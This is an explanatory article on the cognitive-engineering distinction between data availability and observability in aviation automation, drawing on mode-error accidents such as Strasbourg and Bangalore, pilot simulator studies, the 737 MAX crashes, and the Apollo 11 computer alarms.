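# Data availability and observability: when people can see what automation is doing

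## What is the difference between having data about a machine and being able to observe it?

In cognitive engineering, the field that studies how people and complex machines do skilled work together, observability is how well a display lets a given observer, in a given context, extract meaning from data. Data availability is weaker, and means only that the data exists in some form in some location. A supervisor can have every necessary fact available in a cockpit or control room and still be unaware that anything has changed. David Woods of Ohio State University, Nadine Sarter, later of the University of Illinois, and several colleagues worked out the distinction in the 1990s, largely from studies of airline pilots. Control theorists and software engineers use the term "observability" differently.

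### Modes, and losing track of them

From the 1980s, airlines flew aircraft whose computers could do much of the flying. Crews of the most advanced ones could program the automation to control the aircraft from shortly after takeoff through landing. Pilots moved the controls less and supervised more. They entered targets such as an altitude or a speed, chose how the computers would reach them, and checked that the computers did so.

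Each such method is a mode. More generally, a mode is a setting that determines how an automated system behaves and how it interprets what people enter. For example, a pocket calculator gives a different answer for the sine of 30 depending on whether it is set to degrees or radians. A mode error occurs when someone acts in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. This happens when the user has lost track of the setting and the machine treats the same input differently in different modes.

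*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a flight deck on which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display. "Two-thousand-five-hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken, but the two targets looked almost the same on the display, and the pilot had to notice a label to know which was active. This kind of mode error may have helped start the chain of events that led to the 1992 airliner crash near Strasbourg. The pilot appears to have entered 33, meaning a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the automation was in a mode that interpreted the digits as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

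A calculator stays in one mode until someone changes it, but the automation on these aircraft may change modes without a new command, which is called an indirect mode change. This can happen, for instance, when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the crew programmed earlier, or when a built-in protection activates to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot's input can also have a second effect that the pilot did not ask for.

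The crash at Bangalore in 1990 seems to have involved a change of this last kind. During the approach, the automation went into OPEN DESCENT mode, which controls speed by raising or lowering the nose and leaves the engines at idle. To stay on the glidepath at the selected speed, the crew needed a mode that controls speed with thrust. Instead, the guidance bars on the pilot's display directed him well below the proper profile. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

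The automation could enter OPEN DESCENT in at least five ways, only two of which involved selecting it manually. In Woods and colleagues' tentative reconstruction of the case, the aircraft had come within 200 feet of an altitude entered earlier, which put the automation into another mode, ALTITUDE ACQUISITION. Selecting a lower altitude in that mode also activated OPEN DESCENT. The pilot may not have known that he was inside the 200-foot band. If so, he had no reason to expect a mode change and little reason to check for one.

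The pilot could have looked at the flight mode annunciations, short texts on the main flight display that name the active automation modes. The data was visible in the ordinary sense.

### Automation surprises

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report for NASA, lists several questions that pilots asked when automation surprised them: "What is it doing now?", "How did I get into this mode?", "Why did it do this?" The questions paraphrase what pilots told the researchers, and they extend a list published in 1989 by Earl Wiener, who studied the first generations of automated airliners. Some are closer to complaints, such as one pilot's question about how to stop the machine from doing what it was doing.

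An automation surprise occurs when automation acts, or fails to act, in a way its users did not expect. The problem starts earlier, when a mode error or an indirect mode change leaves the crew mistaken about what the automation is set up to do. The mistake can then persist for some time with nothing visibly wrong. According to Woods and Sarter, crews in most cases discovered it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through a target altitude without leveling off or passing the point where the descent should have begun, rather than by reading the displays that report the automation's state. By then there may be little time left to recover.

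In their account, surprises are most likely when three conditions hold. The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its human partner. The users have gaps in their mental models (their understanding of how the machine works in different situations). Feedback is weak about what the automation is doing, and will do, relative to the state of the world. If the reconstruction is right, the Bangalore case met all three conditions. The mode changed without anyone asking for it, the pilot may not have had in mind the rule about a 200-foot band, and the notice was a small change of text.

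Woods and Sarter say that the evidence for this is strong. It comes from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and many conversations with pilots and instructors, and the agreement among such different sources lends it some support. But they don't count surprises with and without each condition, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributes, or whether two conditions would produce nearly as many surprises as all three. They also say that most of these breakdowns end harmlessly. Pilots learn which modes to avoid and when to switch the automation off, and their skill hides much of the poor design. Surprises are therefore far more common than accidents, and a low accident rate is weak evidence that crews can follow what the automation is doing.

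### The two definitions

The 1998 NASA report distinguishes data availability, "the mere presence of data in some form in some location", from observability. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, defines both terms in nearly the same words. Both reports use flight mode annunciations as their example of very low observability and quote a pilot's remark that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it".

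A display has high observability when the observer needs little effort to see what the data means. In both reports, observability "refers to the cognitive work needed to extract meaning from available data", which, read literally, would make a display more observable the more work it demanded. The authors plainly intend the reverse, since they rate the annunciations low because pilots must work hard to get anything from them.

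The definition describes a relation among data, an observer and the context of observation. A list of the signals in a cockpit is enough to establish which data are available, but not whether a pilot can observe what the automation is doing. An annunciation might inform a rested pilot who happens to be looking at it in level flight, but fail to inform the same pilot ten minutes later on a busy approach. Woods and Sarter describe observability as the result of an interplay between a user who knows when to look for what and a system that structures its data to guide attention. Training can improve the user's knowledge but can do little about how the system structures its data. They report that telling pilots to watch the annunciations more closely, or to call out each change, is generally ineffective when the situation keeps changing.

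The authors' critical test of observability is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. In their view, a display that shows people only what they expect or request only makes data available.

The distinction matters in practice because people are often blamed for missing data that was present. In the NASA report, Woods and Sarter describe accidents in which a crew and its automation together turned a minor event into a disaster. Reviewers of such accidents, who know the outcome, tend to say that all the necessary data was available and to ask why nobody put it together. Designers say that the system performed as designed. The report quotes a 1997 Airbus presentation that described "clear misuse of automation" in the crashes of "trouble free aircraft". That verdict is reasonable if the standard is availability, since the annunciation was correct,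 the pilot failed to read it, and the remedy is a more careful pilot. But if the standard is observability, a correct annunciation that crews regularly overlook is a defect in how the pilot and display work together.

Woods and Sarter hold the second view, but they are equally firm that it does not shift the blame from the pilot to the designer. They think that blaming "human error" and blaming "over-automation" both make the mistake of treating the person and the machine as separate and asking which one failed. One can partly disagree, since pilots do have a duty to monitor, and a display can't help a crew that never looks at it. Still, when many trained pilots miss the same kind of change on the same kind of display, finding better pilots is unlikely to solve the problem.

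The problem does not shrink as computers improve. In the Air Force report, Woods and colleagues describe a "data availability paradox" in which technology keeps increasing the amount of data people can reach, while their ability to interpret it has grown slowly or not at all. Everyone involved agrees that more access is a benefit in principle, but they also complain that they cannot find what matters.

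The idea of observability developed over several years. In 1990, Donald Norman argued that the problem with automation was poor feedback rather than too much automation. By 1994, in *Behind Human Error*, Woods and his co-authors were using "low observability" to mean a lack of salient feedback about modes. Both 1998 reports cite a 1997 handbook chapter, "Automation Surprises", by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings, for the account of observability as an interplay between user and system. The NASA report was republished as a book chapter, Woods and Sarter (2000).

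### Why a more independent machine needs to be easier to observe

Woods and Sarter hold that observability has to increase as machines gain autonomy and authority. Autonomy is the ability to carry on without new instructions. Authority is the power people have delegated to the machine, which may include the power to override them.

Woods and colleagues had supplied much of the reasoning about autonomy in 1994. Early devices did nothing until an operator acted, so the operator had to act for an error to occur. When a single mode can carry out a long sequence of tasks by itself, an input takes longer to show its effect, and a mistaken setting can go unnoticed for a long time. Autonomy also makes errors of omission possible, in which the supervisor fails to step in when the automation is heading toward an unwanted result. To avoid these errors, the supervisor has to know what the machine is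 about to do. A display that was good enough for an early device can therefore become inadequate, even if no one changes it, when the machine does more by itself.

The more authority an automated system has, the more harm it can do before people realize what it is doing. Dekker and Woods (2024) argue this in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* using the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too far. For every pilot input on the elevator, MCAS made double that input in the opposite direction on the horizontal stabilizer, and it could start again five seconds after switching itself off. Before the first crash, Lion Air flight 610, neither manuals nor training described MCAS by name, and the crew had no signal that it was causing their trouble.

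The Lion Air example strongly supports the claim about authority. It illustrates the distinction between availability and observability less well, because the crew had no data about MCAS to overlook. The cockpit did not meet even the weaker standard, availability. In slides for a seminar in Norway, Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents, arguing that the consequences of misbehavior grow as people delegate more authority to more capable software.

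Better feedback is one way to keep the balance, but Woods and Sarter do not think it is the only one. Manufacturers could also remove modes. Few pilots need all of them, and some airlines teach only a "basic" set in transition training and leave pilots to learn the rest while flying in service. But airlines disagree about which modes are basic, and because no single party decided to make the aircraft so complicated, it is hard to find one that will simplify it.

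### Directability

Seeing what a machine is doing is of limited use to a person who can do nothing about it. Directability is the ability to redirect an automated system without taking over completely. The idea was already in the 1998 NASA report, where Woods and Sarter object to systems that offer only fully automatic or fully manual control. Then either the machine does the whole job without the benefit of what the person knows, or the person takes over the whole job, usually in a deteriorating situation and without the tools that the automation provided. Woods and Sarter want users to be able to sometimes take detailed control of one part of a problem, and at other times make a general correction and let the machine carry on.

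Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, treat observability and directability as the basic requirements for cooperation between people and automated agents. Users need to see what the agents are doing and what they will do next, in relation to the state of whatever the agents are controlling. They also need to be able to redirect the agents fluently when they recognize a need to intervene. Designers have to build in both properties from the beginning. *Ten challenges for making automation a ‘team player’ in joint human-agent activity* (2020), a summary of a paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues, lists directability, mutual predictability and common ground (the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share) as requirements of joint work.

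By the time of the second 737 MAX crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the public knew about MCAS and pilots had a recommended procedure for dealing with it, which required turning a trim wheel by hand. As Dekker and Woods recount, the aircraft was by then diving too fast for manual effort to overcome the aerodynamic forces on the tail. The remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS.

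## What did pilots miss that was on their displays?

Nadine Sarter and David Woods did their early research on this question with pilots of the Boeing 737-300, an airliner whose flight management system can fly a programmed route by itself. Pilots use the mode control panel to dial in single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, and press a button to select a mode. They use the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, to program a sequence of targets spread over many pages. The flight mode annunciations on each pilot's main display show the resulting modes.

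### Surprises that pilots reported

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe a survey they sent to 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 (about 15 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 67 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Earl Wiener had earlier given the same two statements to Boeing 757 pilots, and about 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it still surprised them. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to answer Sarter and Woods's survey, so its percentages are a poor estimate of how common surprises were across the airline.

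The survey also asked pilots to describe what had happened. Many of their descriptions concerned vertical navigation, a mode in which the computers calculate and fly a climb or descent. In 38 reports, pilots could not follow the calculations, or the aircraft flew the path in a way they had not expected. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the system had left the mode that holds a chosen rate of climb or descent because the airspeed had strayed too far from its target. The aircraft could then climb or descend at a very different rate.

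In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude they had entered in the control display unit. Nothing seemed wrong until the aircraft reached the point where its descent should have begun and kept flying level. While the pilots worked out why, its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they did start the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

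Some complaints were not about observability. For example, most of the 54 reports about entering data came from the airline's aircraft running three slightly different versions of the software.

Sarter also watched ten crews in 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300. The crews mastered the basics in about the first three sessions, but in later ones they still had trouble keeping track of mode changes they had not commanded. For instance, when the aircraft levels off, the system switches by itself to a mode that holds the altitude, and the pilot must select a climb mode again before going higher.

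### A simulated flight with planned problems

Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into a simulated flight for 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours' experience in computerized cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each spent about an hour flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. An instructor acted as copilot and air traffic controller, and an observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions in quiet periods.

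Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. On seven less routine tasks, more than 14 showed gaps. One of these tasks was abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the throttles forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. A pilot who pulls them back before then must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the throttles will advance again. Sixteen pilots left out this step when they described the procedure, and three of them realized they had omitted it only when the researchers asked about it. Only five pilots could name both of the annunciations that show what the autothrottle is doing during takeoff.

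The clearest case came during the final approach, when the researchers simulated the loss of the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. At about 3,000 feet, the glideslope indication and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realize there was a problem, although they were looking directly at that display. The researchers did not time these delays precisely. They concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to tell a pilot that something has failed.

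In another part of the flight, eight pilots selected the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude on the mode control panel. They were surprised when the aircraft did not start descending. Five of the eight were experienced pilots.

Much of the study tested what pilots knew rather than what they noticed. Pilots might still see an annunciation they could not predict, or on a busy approach miss one they could. The scenario also packed known trouble spots into a single hour, so its failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary flights. Woods and colleagues acknowledged in 1994 that nobody studies human error as a purely detached observer, and here the researchers chose the trouble spots themselves, though they drew them from pilots' own reports.

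### Not looking, not noticing and not understanding

A pilot may never look at an annunciation, may look straight at it without noticing that it has changed, or may read it correctly without understanding what the aircraft will do as a result. All three failures can leave a crew with the same misunderstanding, and a researcher who only watches how the pilot flies can't easily tell them apart.

A later study addressed this by recording eye movements. Randy Mumaw of Boeing worked on it with Christopher Wickens and Sarter, both then at the University of Illinois, and researchers at NASA. Mumaw (2000) describes the design in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator of the Boeing 747-400, the only aircraft type they were flying at the time.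 The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and how they handled a series of events, then tested their understanding of the automation.

Some of the events required the pilots to recover a mode after a change of clearance. Three others were artificial changes to the annunciations themselves, two to the pitch mode (which governs nose-up or nose-down attitude) and one to the autothrottle mode. Presumably the aircraft kept flying as before, so pilots could discover these changes only by reading the display. If so, the artificial changes are a purer test of whether pilots read the display than most real incidents, in which the aircraft eventually behaves oddly.

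The team found that pilots watched basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, far more than the indications of how the automation was configured. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the system changed modes by itself. In other cases, they did not process an annunciation well enough to understand how the aircraft would behave. The researchers traced these problems to low observability and gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

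Eye tracking shows only whether a pilot looked at an indication. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the team's 2007 publication as evidence that a person can look at an indication and remain unaware of it, or fail to understand it. A pilot may also know something without having looked directly at where it is displayed. To tell whether a pilot failed to notice an indication or failed to understand it, researchers need other evidence too, such as what the pilot says or does with the controls. The 747-400 study's test of understanding helped, but a pilot who answers a question correctly after the flight may not have had the answer in mind during it.

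Mumaw also listed reasons even a conscientious pilot might look in the wrong place. Pilots select modes on one panel but have to confirm them on another display. Some changes happen without pilot input, so there is no action to remind a pilot to check. And in 2000, pilots had no clear guidance on how to monitor a computerized cockpit.

### Finding out from the aircraft

Pilots' preference for basic flight parameters helps explain why they usually discovered a mismatch from the aircraft's behavior. The preference is sensible, because an aircraft that is too slow or too low is in danger in any mode. But speed and altitude show a wrong mode only through its effects, which take time to build up.

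Suppose the automation changes mode while the aircraft is flying level, and the new mode will not start the next descent. The annunciation changes immediately, but the altitude stays correct until the descent is due. The crew then has to notice the deviation, work out its cause and choose a response. If they had read the annunciation, they could have done most of this before the aircraft left its intended path. The crew that forgot to update its cruise altitude lost time this way, although their problem began with an outdated entry.

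*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), a NASA researcher's article on supervising automation, mentions a much worse case, the downing of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. It was probably due in part to the pilots not recognizing that their Boeing 747 had stayed in "heading mode" instead of switching to "navigation mode". They needed to notice that an expected change had not happened, and there are few hints of that when an aircraft is flying steadily on a heading.

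A simulator experiment suggests that people can be slow to notice the aircraft's behavior too. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked airline pilots to fly approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. The pilots monitored the approach on displays at eye level and on the instrument panel. On one approach, an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode instead, which made the aircraft descend steeply below the proper path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had deviated significantly from that path.

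Pilots sometimes notice a mode change only when an alarm sounds. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a captain whose first officer was cleaning the controls of a DC-9 with a wet wipe in February 2007. The first officer accidentally switched the autopilot from holding 34,000 feet to climbing. Light turbulence masked the slow climb, and the crew reacted when an altitude alert sounded at 34,250 feet. They had time to correct the error at that height and rate of climb, but a crew descending toward high ground would have had much less.

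### The Strasbourg accident

An Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter struck a mountain near Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), 87 of the 96 people on board died. The captain had flown for 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them in an A320.

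The crew had planned to approach from the other end of the runway and then circle to land. When the controller warned them that departing aircraft would delay this, they said they would instead fly the full radio beacon approach. The controller offered to shorten it by guiding them with radar, and they accepted, but the guidance did not position them to line up in time. The commission of inquiry, whose conclusions the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, found that the crew's workload peaked suddenly as they corrected their course, prepared the aircraft for landing and began the descent.

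The pilots started down at about the right place. The commission identified the key event as their descent at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, and their failure to correct it. It was dark and the aircraft was in cloud. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* adds that the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

The usual explanation is the mode error already described, in which the pilot entered an angle and the automation applied it as a rate. The Aviation Safety Network gives the entry as −3.3, and the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, gives it as −33, but the same confusion is possible with either.

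The figures are consistent with each other. An aircraft's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so a descent of 800 feet per minute at that angle implies a ground speed of about 13,900 feet per minute, or 137 knots. At the same speed, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute has an angle of about 13 degrees, roughly four times as steep.

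RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a research group's synopsis, allows a second check. It puts the start of the descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the beacon, and the impact at 2,620 feet, 9 miles from it. A 3.3-degree descent would have lost about 700 feet over those two miles, leaving the aircraft at 4,300 feet, well above the mountain. Losing 2,380 feet at 3,300 feet per minute takes about 43 seconds, and covering two miles in that time requires a speed of about 166 knots, somewhat faster than the first estimate. At that speed, the correct rate of descent would have been about 970 feet per minute, still less than a third of the actual one. The distances are rounded, so the true speed may lie between the two estimates.

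Those 43 seconds show how little time a crew may have if it relies on the aircraft's behavior. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 30 seconds after the descent began, the controller asked the crew to report when they passed the beacon, and they acknowledged. If the aircraft was descending at a steady 3,300 feet per minute, it had lost about 1,650 feet by then, and a pilot who noticed the problem during that call would have had about 13 seconds to stop the descent before the aircraft hit the mountain.

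The match between the two readings is persuasive evidence that the crew confused the modes, but not proof. According to the FAA, investigators inferred from the cockpit voice recording that the crew intended a 3.3-degree descent, and determined that the commanded rate was 3,300 feet per minute. They could not conclusively establish that selecting the wrong mode explained the difference. The Aviation Safety Network nevertheless states as fact that the crew did not notice which mode they were in.

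Adenot and Nehme's slides, *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, give two hypotheses with different implications for observability. In the first, the captain forgot to change out of vertical speed mode before dialing 3.3, and a more noticeable display of the mode might have helped. In the second, he meant to use vertical speed mode but dialed 3.3 automatically because it was the number from his briefing. He would then have known the mode but entered the wrong number.

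In both cases, the crew failed to notice or correct the descent rate itself. The commission did establish this failure, and descent rate is a basic flight parameter, the sort of information that the 747-400 pilots watched most. The accident therefore supports the general claim that correct data can go unused when a crew is busy, but it is weaker evidence that the mode annunciation in particular was to blame.

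### Training, complacency and the number of modes

Poor training is a serious rival explanation for missed mode changes, since experience clearly helps. In the 737-300 survey, 14 percent of pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed that it still surprised them, compared with 43 percent of those with more. Pilots who had come from another computerized aircraft also reported fewer surprises. In the simulator, five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot, at least once, to activate the mode that would use a new target they had entered.

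In a simulator study, five of 14 experienced pilots could not say what the system would do if they asked for an excessive rate of climb, although line pilots had often reported surprises of this kind. Some knew a rule when asked about it but did not apply it in the simulated flight. Others had not realized they lacked the knowledge, including one who told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this."

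The effects of poor training are also hard to separate from those of poor displays. Mumaw reported that transition courses focused on how to operate the automation and taught too little about why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode, and that airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. Pilots learn on the job by comparing what they expected with what happened, but Mumaw also found that the aircraft gave them too little feedback on the system's state. With better feedback, they would probably learn more from the same hours of flying.

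Complacency is another common explanation. *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior* describes it as the risk that pilots who rely heavily on automation will monitor their instruments poorly, and reports that improper monitoring played a part in 80 percent of major US accidents between 1978 and 1990. But the term "improper monitoring" doesn't explain why crews missed things. The 747-400 pilots watched the basic flight parameters closely, so they were not simply ignoring their instruments. Some of the 737-300 pilots missed the loss of the glideslope while looking at the display where it had been. The Strasbourg crew was overloaded at the critical moment. Its captain had also overridden the autopilot seven weeks earlier, when another A320 began an unexplained descent at 5,000 feet per minute, so he was at least capable of doubting the automation.

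Complacency may still explain some of the cases in which pilots didn't look at the annunciations. A pilot who has selected the same mode hundreds of times and always seen it engage has little reason to check again, and may consider skipping the check a good use of his time. Researchers who measure only where people look can't tell whether a pilot skipped a check because of misplaced trust or reasonable priorities.

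The number of modes matters mostly because it adds to what pilots must know. In ten of the survey's reports, pilots complained of having too many ways to do a task. Another fourteen reports concerned rarely used modes and features, but the pilots did not think those were critically important. The confusion that Johnson and Pritchett tested, and that may have occurred at Strasbourg, involved two modes that are both useful on an approach. Removing rarely used modes would shorten training but would not prevent that confusion.

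Of the three, poor training has the best support, but weak feedback also contributes. Sarter and Woods never compared a better-trained group with a group that had a better display, so their studies don't show how many missed changes each improvement would have prevented.

The evidence that the problem persists is less precise. In autumn 2024, Barshi judged that people still struggle to supervise automation, even though airlines put great effort into teaching pilots the sequence of modes in a flight. He cites research from Wiener's work in the 1980s to Dekker and Woods's 2024 paper on the 737 MAX, but gives no new count of how often crews miss a mode change. The rates from the 1990s may no longer hold for pilots who have spent their whole careers in computerized cockpits, though those pilots still rely on flight mode annunciations to learn which mode is active.

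## Why can a display full of correct data fail to inform?

The pilots in these studies mostly overlooked a single short text. In control rooms and intelligence offices, people more often face many correct items and cannot tell which matter. Woods and colleagues tried to explain why in the Air Force report. They wrote about intelligence analysts but drew much of their argument from earlier studies of cockpits, nuclear plants, operating rooms and space mission control.

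In the data availability paradox, access to data outruns the ability to interpret it. The same advances that make a needed fact available also surround it with other facts. After lightning struck Apollo 12, a controller in Houston saw all the alarm lights come on and found them "absolutely no help at all". An operator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant said after the 1979 accident that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. A panel with one light per fault works well when one thing fails, but when one cause sets off dozens of lights, the operator has to work out which of them points to the cause.

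Yet people can be very good at finding what matters in a mass of data. In August 1977, the astronomer Jerry Ehman marked six characters on a printout from a radio telescope in Ohio and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The printout had 50 columns, one for each radio channel. Every 12 seconds, a new character in each column showed the signal's strength, with letters for strengths above nine. The characters Ehman marked, 6EQUJ5, stood for strengths of 6, 14, 26, 30, 19 and 5. This rise and fall matched what the telescope would record as the Earth's rotation carried its beam across a fixed source in the sky.

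Most people would see the page as a jumble, but Ehman knew how the characters worked, what years of ordinary background looked like and what he was searching for. The crude layout also helped by putting the channels side by side, so an unusual run stood out.

### One message, several meanings

Woods and colleagues call the underlying difficulty context sensitivity. The meaning of a piece of data depends on other data, past events, and the observer's goals and expectations. Their main example is a message from an industrial plant that valve X is closed. As the operator learns more about the situation, the meaning of the message can change even though its wording stays the same.

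| What the operator also knows | What the closed valve means | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | The valve is in a certain position | None yet |
| The valve should be open in the current mode of operation | A component is in the wrong position | Open it |
| Path A to reservoir H runs through the valve | The plant cannot rely on path A to supply H | Restore the path, or plan without it |
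| The plant is using path A now, and the flow is below target | The supply to H is failing | Repair it, or cope with the loss |
| Another path can supply H, or H is unimportant at present | A minor fault | Deal with something more important |

A display that shows only the valve's position leaves the operator to work out what that position means from memory and other displays. If the other path to H fails an hour later, a closed valve that the operator rightly ignored becomes urgent, even though its indication has not changed.

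What an alarm means also depends on what the operator is thinking when it sounds. During normal running, it may be the first sign of trouble. During a diagnosis, it may support one explanation, count against another or suggest a new one. If the operator has settled on a diagnosis and started a repair, it may mean that the diagnosis was wrong, because the plant is not responding as it should.

The same is true outside engineering. During the 1997 civil war in Zaire, many reports described a town falling to the rebels, but the significance differed from town to town. Lubumbashi's fall mattered because of its mineral resources. Kasindi's showed that Ugandan allies had crossed the border, and Kisangani's showed that the rebels could fight government forces effectively. An analyst who only counted captured towns would have missed these differences.

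Woods and colleagues conclude that information is a relation between the data, the world and an observer's interests. They also conclude that no fact has a fixed significance, which is too strong. A warning that an aircraft is about to hit the ground calls for the same response almost every time it sounds, and designers can safely treat its significance as fixed. But few signals in a large plant are like that, and those that are tend to cause the least confusion.

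### The Apollo 11 alarms

During the first Moon landing, the crew received a correct signal that was hard to interpret. A little over five minutes into the lunar module's final descent, its guidance computer turned on an alarm light and displayed the code 1202. Neil Armstrong asked mission control for "a reading on the 1202 Program Alarm". According to the transcript in NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal*, 27 seconds passed between his first report of an alarm and the reply that the landing could continue.

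The code had an exact meaning. Peter Adler, one of the programmers of the lunar module's computer, explains in his recollection *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998) that every job the computer ran needed a small block of memory, and some jobs also needed a larger one. Code 1202 meant that no small block was free, and 1201 meant that no larger block was free. Neither fact alone was enough to determine whether it was safe to land.

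MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a memo that the software's developers sent to NASA two weeks after the landing, traces the alarms to a radar switch. The crew's checklist had put the switch in a position that made the radar's electronics send the computer up to 12,800 meaningless requests a second. Each request took 11.72 millionths of a second, so together they used 0.15 seconds of every second, or 15 percent of the computer's time. The developers had made sure that the landing program could tolerate a loss of about 10 percent. With 15 percent gone, the job that handled navigation and guidance sometimes had not finished when its next run was due two seconds later. Unfinished copies piled up until the memory blocks ran out. (Adler remembers radar jobs filling the memory, but the memo is much closer to the event and more detailed.)

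The computer responded by clearing every job and restarting only the essential ones, which could cure a temporary overload. The same code would also appear for a permanent overload, which the memo calls "the very dangerous situation".

To tell them apart, a controller needed to know how often the alarm had occurred and whether the spacecraft was otherwise behaving properly. Mission control had written rules along these lines before the flight. In the version that Woods and colleagues quote, a controller could ignore certain alarms if they happened once, or repeatedly while the other indicators were fine. Other alarms required an immediate abort. The computer raised five alarms in under five minutes, three of them within about 40 seconds. One of those three was a 1201 rather than a 1202, but the difference did not affect the decision, and mission control answered, "Same type. We're Go."

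People who received the same code understood it very differently. Michael Collins, orbiting overhead, started looking for it in his checklist. According to Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11*, the entry called it an "executive overflow", but Houston replied before he found it. In a back room at mission control, the engineer Jack Garman had a list of all the computer's alarms that he had made for the landing. NASA says this preparation is why he knew at once that the computer was only temporarily overloaded.

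Controllers had learned that they needed such rules in a simulation before the mission, when they aborted a landing unnecessarily because of a similar alarm. NASA identifies the alarm as a 1201, whereas *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms*, an obituary, implies that it was a 1202. Buzz Aldrin, who was responsible for monitoring the computer during the landing, recalled that the flight director told his staff after the simulation to study such alarms. Aldrin said that nobody passed the results on to him and that he was "very much in the dark".

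The alarm got the crew's attention. Garman compared the general warning signal to a fire alarm going off in a closet. Armstrong said afterwards that the alarms had kept the crew's attention inside the cockpit, and that they hadn't been able to look at the landing area until they were below 2,000 feet. Aldrin noticed on his own that the alarm seemed to come up when he had a particular set of figures on the computer's display, and he later asked Houston to supply one of those figures instead.

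This case is good evidence for context sensitivity but weaker evidence that better displays are the answer, because a list drawn up in advance and a person who understood it were enough. That was feasible because one engineer could list every alarm and work out what each might mean. Even so, nobody had foreseen the cause. According to the memo, some people knew how the radar was connected to the computer, and many knew what a 15 percent loss of time would do, but the two groups "never got together on the subject".

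### Three diagnoses of data overload

Woods and colleagues compare three explanations of why people are overwhelmed by data. The first is clutter, in which case designers should put less on the screen. The second is a workload bottleneck, in which case people have too many items to examine in the time available and automation should do some of the reading. Their own explanation is that people cannot know beforehand which items will matter, so designers should organize the data to help them find out.

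The Apollo 11 alarms fit the last explanation best. The computer's display had little clutter and the crew could quickly read a four-digit code, but they had no way to see what the code implied for the landing. Clutter was more of a problem for the Apollo 12 controller, who saw every light on at once.

The explanations can also be true together. Woods and colleagues accept that intelligence analysts, who could once read every relevant message, now have far too many to read, but they reject the idea that saving time is enough. If an analyst knows what to look for, the task is a search, which may be hard but has a clear goal. A faster search does not help the analyst recognize which part of the data needs examining as the situation changes, and Woods and colleagues argue in a shorter paper with Klaus Christoffersen that this earlier step is the central difficulty.

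### Why organization matters more than quantity

In the early 1980s, designers who saw data overload as clutter proposed limits on how much a screen could show. One guideline set the ideal share of lit pixels at 18 percent. Woods and colleagues think such limits measure the wrong thing, and they borrow an example from the psychologist Max Wertheimer. Someone looking out of a window sees a house, trees and sky, even though they might in theory count 327 shades of brightness and color.

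Human vision groups the shades into objects before the person deliberately attends to any of them, so the person has only a few things to choose from. Attention can shift because of the person's goals, as when someone looks for a particular house, or because of the scene, as when something moves suddenly. People tend to notice departures from what is usual more readily than absolute levels.

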